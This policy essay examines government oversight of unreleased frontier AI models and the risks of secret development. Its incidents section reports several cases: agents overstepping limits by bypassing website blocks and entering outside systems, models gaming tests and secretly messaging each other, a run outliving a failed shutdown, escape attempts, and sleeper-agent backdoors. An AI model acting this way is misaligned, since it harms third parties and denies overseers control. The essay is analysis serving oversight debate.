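Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

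With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Still, finishing three times in ten requires high reliability at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one mistake ended the attack, the model would have to get each step right about 96.3 per cent of the time, since 0.963³² is about 0.3.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. On a real network, the defenders might notice the first failure and block that way in, so the chance could be much lower.

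Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software access to Mythos, and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems before criminals had similar tools. Within weeks, there were reports that unauthorised users had also gained access, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

Governments knew about Mythos by April at the latest, when Anthropic announced it. Some American officials may have known earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By early June, press reports said the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

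### Whether it was ahead of the government

Mythos Preview was probably better than any language model the US government had built for itself. The government could afford to build a secret rival, since American intelligence agencies have a combined budget of more than $100 billion a year, many times the cost of a frontier training run. Hiding tens of thousands of chips and hiring researchers whom the companies also want would be harder. On 5 June, President Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make "the most advanced frontier models" widely available to their staff, which also suggests that the government relies on companies.

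There is much less evidence that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than the government's human experts. State hackers were using zero-days long before language models could write code. Stuxnet, the program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, used four zero-days, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The British test evaluated the model on a simulated network and did not compare it with the NSA's best teams, equipped with the tools they had collected over decades.

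The model's advantage may have been speed and cost. An agency with a limited number of skilled people has to choose which programs to examine, while a company can run many copies of a model at once. The NSA's reported use of Mythos fits this explanation, because a tool that is worse than the best expert can still be valuable if it does a month of the expert's work in an afternoon.

The encryption disclosures are equally hard to interpret. The weaknesses that press reports called "previously unknown" may already have been known to an agency with good reason not to admit it. Outsiders have been wrong before about who was ahead. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out the principles of public-key encryption in the early 1970s, several years before American academics published the idea, but Britain did not reveal this until 1997.

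The evidence supports only the claim that in spring 2026 a company had the best publicly known hacking model, and that US agencies wanted to use it. Only people with a security clearance could judge whether it exceeded everything the government had, and even they might not know about every programme.

### What the federal government did in 2026

Washington responded with a series of separate measures, most of them designed for models that a company sells or shares.

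| Measure | Date in 2026 | What the government could do | Does it reach a model the company never plans to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Anthropic from Pentagon supply | 3 March | Refuse Anthropic's products and keep contractors from using them | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | Test a model before other partners get it, if the developer agrees | Only if the developer volunteers it |
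| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 12 June | Keep two named models from foreigners | Not as written, though export law could |
| Review framework | Finished 1 August | Unclear, because the text was secret | Unknown |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Rely on companies' own controls and auditors | Probably, but the government may not see the results |
| Jay Clayton's task force | October | Press companies to report incidents and keep their promises | Mainly if something goes wrong |

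#### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company supported lawful national security work but wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

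When the negotiations failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco rejected the government's use of that law and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The other law covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one.

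The majority did not think Anthropic had bad intentions, but held that the law did not require them. It accepted the government's evidence that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that the company had said a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during active operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court found this concern reasonable and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Anthropic was still contesting the ruling in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

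The dispute shows how little control the Pentagon had over Anthropic. It could stop buying from the company and tell contractors to do the same, but it did not make Anthropic drop its two limits. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes Anthropic engineers working on operations against China inside the NSA, which is part of the same department. That same year, the department's lawyers were defending its decision to exclude the company. An earlier judgment that the designation had effectively ended Anthropic's federal work therefore looks too strong.

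The exclusion applies to what the department and its contractors buy or use. It gives officials no right to see a model that Anthropic keeps internal.

#### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop a classified set of tests. The director of the NSA then decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".

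A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or other advance permission to develop or release a model.

A company that never plans to release a model has no release date from which to count back 30 days. But another clause lets developers ask the government whether "model(s) under development" meet the threshold, so a company could volunteer an internal model for assessment. The America First Policy Institute points out that this clause leaves open whether officials would get to test the model, and at what stage. The definition covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that was highly skilled at designing pathogens but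 mediocre at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. Three weeks after Trump signed the order, officials were reportedly still asking Meta to share its models (Moon, 2026, *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*). But several AI executives reportedly believed the government now expected early access whatever the order said. A company that needs permits, chips and federal contracts may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

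#### The export controls

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from providing two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person or to anyone outside the United States. His department had reportedly learned, after a warning from Amazon's cloud business, that users could "jailbreak" the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards). Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions.

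The controls applied to foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. But the company cut off everyone, even its trusted partners, perhaps because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. On 26 June the department allowed selected partners and their foreign employees to use the models again. Four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which the public had been without for about 18 days.

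In June, one government department used export law to cut users off from two frontier models almost at once, without a new statute or a court hearing. Just Security had therefore overstated the case in April when it wrote that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview widely. But export law did not let the department make Anthropic hand over a model or repair one, although the company had an obvious incentive to make the repairs.

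Export control comes closer than the other measures to reaching a model that a company never plans to release. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, even inside the company's own offices. But a reportedly leaked version of Lutnick's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some reports suggested that a successor finished training in late June, and the controls did not apply to it. Controlling models by name also requires officials to know that they exist.

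A broader rule covering all unreleased models would be a powerful threat but a poor way to find out what a company has, because it could bar foreign nationals from the systems they were building and perhaps halt the company's research. The America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half of the researchers at leading AI companies are foreign nationals.

#### The unpublished review framework

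Officials finished the framework for the voluntary reviews on 1 August, the deadline in the June order. They showed it to a selected group of technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy favoured the largest companies because only they knew the rules. CBS News found that the White House had still not published the framework by 10 September.

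Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the records and received 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The pages don't show whether the framework covers internal models. Covering them would be consistent with the order, which mentions models under development, but the order rules out using this process to create a licensing requirement. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a company that knows the exact hacking tests could train a model to do badly on them. That would justify hiding the test questions, but not which models the reviews cover, who conducts them or what happens when a model fails.

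#### The Accord and Clayton's task force

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord, a four-point plan with the White House. It relies on internal controls and independent audits, and the companies did not accept a legal duty. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball called it a continuation of self-regulation.

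In early October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. The task force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that it had started work by 16 October with a 120-day timetable and had told companies to report incidents. If the 120 days began that week, they will end in mid-February 2027. The Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate investigations involving AI and to act as Clayton's main contact there, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

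On 3 December, members of Clayton's task force met the companies and set deadlines. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for preventing models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its controls and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. These deadlines come from the White House statement summarised in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the deadlines as official but the Accord as nonbinding.

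Under the timetable, the companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor can help write standards, but one the company chooses and pays has little independence until there is an outside standard for judging the company.

These commitments apply whether or not a company releases a model, so an auditor could examine one that the company uses only for its own research. The Accord is therefore broader than the June order on this point. But none of the December milestones requires a company to send the auditor's findings to the government or give officials access to a model. Clayton would learn from incident reports about an internal model that broke into another company, but not about one that worked without incident. Safe Superintelligence, the company most likely to have a frontier model that it does not plan to sell soon, is not a signatory.

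### Whether Britain, the EU and China have better access

Britain had access to Mythos Preview because Anthropic let the British institute test it. Britain has no law written for frontier models that would compel a developer to allow such testing in future. A good working relationship can give officials more insight than a legal right they rarely use, but the company can end that relationship.

The European Union has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Just Security notes that the AI Act does not specify how far a company must reduce a risk, so companies keep much of the discretion. These powers are also less useful for models used only inside a company, because it is uncertain whether the Act covers them, and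 an order to withdraw a model from the market has no effect if the company never released it.

China has the most ways to command a company. The Cairo Review lists cybersecurity reviews, model registration, control over computing power and channels through the Communist Party, and argues that Beijing has little need to seize companies it can already steer. But Beijing may not know what a company has built. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they too do not cover a model before its release. Party officials may learn about such models informally, but outsiders cannot tell how much they learn.

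### The case for state control

Few people in Washington now propose seizing an AI company. The Cairo Review expects "soft nationalisation", in which companies stay private but the state gradually gains influence over them. The state would first require reports and tests, then require its approval for some releases, and later bring models into classified work and get priority access to them. A formal takeover would follow only if these steps failed or a crisis occurred. Senator Marsha Blackburn has circulated a draft bill that mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. Trump has shown interest in having the government own shares in leading AI companies, as it does in the chipmaker Intel.

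One argument for government control is accountability. Anthropic decided alone who should get a tool that could threaten hospitals and power grids, and voters cannot remove its directors. Just Security considers that decision reasonable but asks what would have happened if a less cautious company had built the model first, or had published the weights, which nobody can recall. It proposes a regulator that can test a model and pause its release, which would give the government some control over release without changing ownership.

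Another argument is that an army that plans around a model needs to know the model will work when soldiers depend on it. The appeals court accepted this reasoning, and a government could not easily run a war if a supplier could veto individual operations. The Pentagon could meet much of this need by using several suppliers or by settling the limits before it signs a contract.

A foreign state that stole an undisclosed model could also gain hacking abilities that the US government lacked and had not prepared for. A government can help a company prevent theft by offering vetted staff, secure sites and warnings from its intelligence agencies. But federal systems are targets too, and the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in one place could attract attackers.

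### The case against it

A state that controls the best models can also misuse them. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose their own targets, and the San Francisco judge found that officials had punished the company for speaking about such matters. A company's veto is an undemocratic safeguard, but this one restrained the government on two questions where Congress had set few specific limits.

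Government ownership would also bring practical problems. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Constitution requires compensation. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, almost eight times what the defence department was due to spend on research, development and testing in 2025. Researchers could also resign the day after a takeover. According to the Cairo Review, this is one reason China has not nationalised its AI companies, since a laboratory that lost its best people could fall behind even with all the chips it needed.

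State control could also affect countries outside the dispute. After the June controls, a foreign bank had reason to wonder whether Washington might cut off its American model without warning. A Chinese model with downloadable weights would look safer in that respect. Beijing may treat closer ties between American companies and spy agencies as proof of a military project and respond in kind.

A government that owned shares in AI companies would face a conflict of interest too. It would have to judge whether a model was safe to release while it stood to gain from the sales. It might also regulate those companies less strictly than their competitors.

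These objections are much stronger against government ownership, or a power to force companies to serve, than against a power to see what companies are doing and stop them. The accountability argument requires only the powers to see and to stop, and the government already has part of the power to stop. It mainly lacks reliable knowledge of which models exist before their developers choose to disclose them.

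Telling the government about such a system would not by itself inform the public, because officials could classify the information. The NSA's tests are classified, and the White House kept even the review framework from most of the companies it might affect. The United States has also long kept some private technology secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials can order an inventor not to publish or patent an invention if disclosure might harm national security, and more than 5,000 such orders have been in force in recent years.

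Secrecy is also harder to break when the government imposes it, because employees who reveal classified information can go to prison, not just risk dismissal and a lawsuit. The people at Anthropic and OpenAI who told Axios about dangerous unreleased models would have taken a far greater risk if the government had classified those models.

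## Whether undisclosed private development is dangerous

The case for letting officials see private AI systems rests on the belief that secret development is dangerous. People hold that belief for different reasons, but the full argument needs four premises:

1. Companies hold some of the most capable systems for a time without outsiders knowing about them.
2. During that time, the systems can harm other people or shift power towards their owners.
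3. The owners have too little reason of their own to prevent this.
4. Earlier disclosure or clearance would reduce the harm.

Someone can accept that a hidden model is risky and still reject the conclusion, for example because publicity would help thieves find it.

### How much is really hidden

A sceptic can say that little stays hidden for long. Employees talk, competitors are rarely more than months behind, and companies like to show off. OpenAI published hundreds of proofs from a model it had not released. Anyone who follows the news knows that strong internal models exist and can guess roughly how good they are. On this view, secrecy hides only the details of a model, and only until its release.

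But the details can matter a great deal. A proof shows that a model is good at mathematics, but not whether it will break into other people's computers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gives an example from image generation. A developer's own version of an image model, without the usual safeguards, can produce a realistic photograph of almost any scene. People can learn to distrust photographs if they know this, but may be fooled if they don't.

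Companies do keep a model's capabilities secret for months, so a modest version of the premise is true. Nobody has shown that a company secretly holds a system years ahead of the public ones, although a well-kept secret would leave little evidence.

### Harm before release

According to METR, a powerful model can do harm before it has any customers if someone steals it, an employee misuses it, or it acts against its developer's wishes.

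#### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, models that companies were testing or using internally reached outside systems several times.

| Outside system | When | Who noticed | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare statistics website | June | OpenAI, in a review in August | An OpenAI agent reached files that were not public |
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, which stopped the attack | OpenAI's models got into its production systems |
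| Systems that Anthropic's models entered in three cases | Before August | Anthropic, in a review after the Hugging Face attack | Unauthorised access |
| US government websites, including the Census Bureau's | Disclosed in September | OpenAI | OpenAI said it did not consider these breaches |
| A public chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring system, within 15 minutes | A training run continued after an automatic shutdown failed |

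At Hugging Face, the models were apparently looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI later found that it had accidentally trained them to cheat and communicate with each other, and that they had been leaving each other messages since May, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*.

The Australian case is the best documented. OpenAI's researchers had an internal model study public spending on medicines. On 18 June, when the Medicare website blocked some of its requests, the model found a way around the blocks. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the access to 18 July, but documents laid before the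 Australian parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), date it to 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

Those documents also show that OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August. The company may therefore have been unaware of what its agent had done for up to 55 days, and after it knew, it took at least 29 more days to tell the government. Its email sat unseen for about 36 hours in a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion either.

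The harm was small. The agent saw health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had not been heavily protected, but he was worried that the agent had bypassed the protections without being asked to.

*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) gives a much larger number, which includes failed attempts and tests in which people were trying to make the models misbehave. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* points out that companies can run a model hundreds of thousands of times, so even rare misbehaviour can happen often. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way.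 At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused tangible harm, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). The few that reached outside organisations are much better evidence of danger than the total, but so far they are evidence of a risk of break-ins rather than catastrophe.

#### Theft and sabotage

A model can be stolen as soon as its weights exist. A company can end the risk from customers by withdrawing the model, and the risk from its own staff by stopping internal use, but METR notes that a thief can still copy a model that nobody is using.

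An unreleased model is also a more valuable target for theft than a public one. AI Frontiers argues that a foreign state that waits for each release before stealing it will always be months behind. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, defined five security levels for AI developers, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states. Google said in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 model was in line with the second-lowest level.

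Known thefts have mostly involved ideas and documents. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres. Model weights have also leaked. Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download.

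Someone with enough access to steal a model could sabotage it instead. In 2024 researchers built "sleeper agents", models that behaved well in safety tests but badly when they met a particular trigger. AI Frontiers warns that if someone corrupted a model that helps train its successors, the fault could pass to every later generation. This has been shown only in experiments, but fewer outsiders look for such faults when a company keeps a model to itself.

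#### Misuse by insiders

An employee with access to a model that refuses nothing could misuse it without having to steal it. METR's objection is partly about legitimacy, because most people would not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use a very powerful system.

Clearview AI provides a small example of how undisclosed private development can be dangerous. While a reporter was investigating the company, it watched for police officers who looked her up with its tool. The company itself, rather than an intruder, was tracking her, and she could not have complained because she did not yet know about it.

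#### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could let a few people seize a state without the help of many others. Until now, they would have needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and either group could refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, people attempting a coup would no longer need their cooperation.

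The three researchers describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems loyal only to him. An insider at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve her, and the model might remain loyal to her after the government or army adopted it. Or a small group could have sole use of a system far better than any other at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Secrecy matters most in the last two cases, because a hidden loyalty works only if nobody finds it, and a group can keep sole access longer if others don't know what they need to match. Stix and colleagues also fear that a company whose models improve one another could gain power unnoticed, before democratic institutions had time to respond.

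An AI company has no army, which is the obvious difficulty with this argument. Foundation, which makes humanoid soldiers, had deployed about ten robots by September 2026, and even the most automated armies depend on people at nearly every step. The argument is a forecast of what would become possible if states handed much more of their armed force to machines. It is still a reason to check models for hidden loyalties before that happens, since checking afterwards might be too late.

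#### The view that only widespread use matters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the best reason to doubt that hidden models change much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing a capability from building products with it and from people and organisations adopting those products. They argue that the large effects come with adoption, which is slow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. A model that nobody outside the company uses has not begun this process.

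They also distinguish capability from power. A model may be able to run a bank, but it controls no money until someone gives it an account. This is a strong reply to fears that a secret model could quickly transform an economy, and a fairly strong one to fears of a coup, since both require many organisations to hand work over to the model first.

The argument that slow adoption limits the danger is weaker for hacking. Hospitals and ministries are already online, so an attacker needs only one working copy of a model, and nobody else has to adopt it. AI research is another exception because a single company can adopt its own model overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders benefit from AI too, and that automated tools for finding software flaws have so far helped them. But while a hacking model is undisclosed, outside defenders can't use it, so its owner, and anyone who steals it,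 has a lead over everyone who might need protection from it.

### Whether companies have enough reason to be careful

Companies want to protect their models from theft, but much of the damage from a theft would fall on other people. Suppose a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of theft by one percentage point is then worth $20 million to the company and $220 million to everyone, including the company. If the precaution costs $100 million, a company that considers only its own losses will not pay for it.

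AI Frontiers adds that the highest security level would be too expensive for any single company. Isolated networks slow research and put off the people a company wants to hire. Some of the work, such as repairing free software that the whole industry uses, also helps competitors who paid nothing. A company that waits until after a theft to improve its security may need years to do so.

Competition makes these dangers worse. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, told Mother Jones that protecting the public means weakening the profit and geopolitical incentives that keep companies developing AI. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

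#### What the companies gave up

The companies' behaviour in 2026 is the main evidence on the other side. After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. The automatic shutdown had failed, and the training run had continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, although it could have sold it.

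A company that withholds a model from customers loses sales but can still use the model for its own research, while its competitors cannot. Pausing training and internal use gives up that advantage too, so it is better evidence that a company will accept a real loss. But OpenAI paused after its models had entered other organisations' systems, and outsiders could not check how complete the pause was.

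A company is also more careful if it expects to be caught, because its expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, but his government knew about the intrusion only because OpenAI had reported it. A company that had said nothing might have faced no inquiry. Secrecy weakens the legal and commercial pressures that might otherwise offset the effects of competition.

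OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, seems to think it is not enough for each developer to be cautious on its own. He published internal measurements even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, because he considered shared safety measures more urgent. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that he also proposed limits that developers would commit to not crossing until they could understand and monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date. A leading company can have selfish reasons to want limits, since they may hold back its challengers. Still, a developer that asks all developers to stop at the same point is admitting that it would be hard to stop on its own.

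Companies have some reason to be careful, and they sometimes spend a lot of money on it. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on the harm. A company has strong reason to prevent an embarrassing break-in that the victim will probably notice, but much less reason to pay for protection against a rare theft when the people harmed with the stolen weapon may never learn where it came from.

### Whether earlier disclosure or clearance would help

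Disclosure can itself be dangerous. If a company publishes a software flaw before anyone has repaired it, criminals can use it. Even the news that something is possible can help a competitor or an enemy. Before August 1945 physicists outside the Manhattan Project could not be sure that an atomic bomb would work, and afterwards every government knew. When OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it kept its method private and hid the model's raw reasoning, but the release still showed competitors that there was a method worth looking for. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that matched o1 on several tests.

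Secrecy also gives defenders time. AI Frontiers calls the months before a release a possible "adaptation buffer", in which security firms can use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. Project Glasswing did this with Mythos Preview. METR, which wants more openness, accepts that keeping a model's existence secret offers some protection against theft.

#### Withholding and concealing

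Most of these are arguments for withholding a model from use, which is a different decision from concealing its existence. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public but disclosed that it existed. Clearview AI let hundreds of police forces use its tool while hiding the company behind a false address.

An owner can keep a dangerous tool from customers who might misuse it by not releasing it. Hiding the tool's existence adds protection only against people who would copy or steal it if they knew of it, and it keeps possible victims from preparing and outsiders from checking the owner's precautions. The risk of misuse by customers is therefore not enough to justify secrecy. Secrecy can still be justified, for instance when a short description of the discovery would let an expert repeat it.

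A company that delays public disclosure can still tell a few people in confidence. METR compares this with how researchers normally report a software flaw to the software's maker before publishing it. OpenAI's reporting policy puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track". Delay may be sensible for public announcements, since the affected organisation needs time to fix the flaw, but that is no reason to delay telling the organisation itself.

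#### What earlier notice would have changed in Australia

If California's 15-day deadline for incident reports had applied to the Medicare case, counting from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard about the breach at least two weeks sooner. The EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would have brought the report forward by at least 24 days. Neither deadline would have prevented the intrusion or shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to notice it. Faster notice would mainly have let officials fix the flaw before a more harmful intruder found it, since OpenAI described the flaw to them when it reported the breach.

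An earlier report would have contained less information. Sam Altman said OpenAI had to work through petabytes of agent logs, and the Australian government was not confident that it understood the incident until a technical briefing on 22 September. But a short warning that something had got into the site would have been enough for the agency to take it offline, as it later did.

An authority that wants test results before it clears a model cannot forbid the tests, and several of the incidents happened while companies were testing their models. It could instead approve the conditions of a test, as the FDA does when it allows a trial of an unproven implant. That might have caught the badly configured environments from which Anthropic's models reached real systems, but it would probably not have stopped the Medicare agent, whose task of researching public spending looked harmless.

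### When each developer decides alone

Secrecy creates another problem when several companies can build the same dangerous technology. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. One wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, did so for sport, and they overran much of the country. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses his case to illustrate that when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic member determines whether it is taken.

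Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of *N* developers studies it independently. Each has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that it is a good idea. The chance that one developer gets it right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each of ten developers has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With twenty developers it is about 64 per cent. The model assumes that all the developers want the best for everyone and are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. A company that stands to profit from going ahead would presumably be more likely to do so.

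Bostrom and colleagues also calculate how cautious a developer should be. In their example, the true values of projects vary around zero, and each developer's estimate contains an error of about the same size. A lone developer should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. With two developers, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least one standard deviation. A developer needs to know roughly how many others face the same choice to apply this rule, and undisclosed projects make that hard to judge.

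#### Are their errors independent?

The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently. But companies read the same papers, hire one another's staff and use similar safety tests, so they will often make the same mistakes. If all ten always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistake would stay at 5 per cent. If they did so half the time and judged independently the rest, it would be about 23 per cent.

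The expected number of developers who go ahead wrongly is half a developer in all three cases (ten times 5 per cent). Shared errors make it less likely that any developer goes ahead wrongly, but more likely that several do so together if it happens. This reduces the danger from a single irreversible release, where one developer is enough to do the damage. It may not reduce the danger from something that gets worse with every company that joins in, such as a race to automate research with poorly monitored models.

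Developers also react to one another. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which helped start the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat; his fear had grown because the German work was secret. If fear of hidden competitors increases each developer's *p* from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten goes ahead rises from 40 to 65 per cent.

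#### The curse also applies to disclosure and clearance

Anyone who knows of a dangerous discovery can publish it alone. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew its mechanism, and all of them kept it secret. Then staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than disclosure. The formula gives some support to the companies' defence of secrecy, because the more people a company tells, the more likely it is that one of them will publish.

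The reverse problem arises when any one member of a group can block something good. If ten authorities each had to approve a beneficial medical model, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would refuse.

The first remedy Bostrom and colleagues consider is for everyone involved to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. Companies that conceal their models from one another cannot do this. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that some of those involved may think sharing is itself too dangerous, and also suggest a vote or deference to existing laws. A developer could also imagine how the others would vote and go ahead only if it expected a majority in favour.

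History gives some reason to resist such conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, although most colleagues with the same security clearance presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an internet forum, cites such cases as evidence that acting alone usually helps. It treats the original paper as conceding that history does not support the principle, but Bostrom and colleagues write only that the record is unclear and that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

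The employees who spoke to Axios about unreleased models also acted against their companies' wishes, and under a strict principle of conformity they would have stayed quiet. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, wants the public to hear from them directly, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The principle of conformity is easier to defend if the imagined vote includes everyone the decision affects, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest it might. The public would probably vote to be told that a dangerous model exists but vote against publishing its weights.

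### The same secret in a ministry

A hypothetical AI model can find unknown flaws in most of the software that hospitals, banks and power companies use. It runs in one guarded building, and a hundred people know about it. Its owner could be a private company or a defence ministry.

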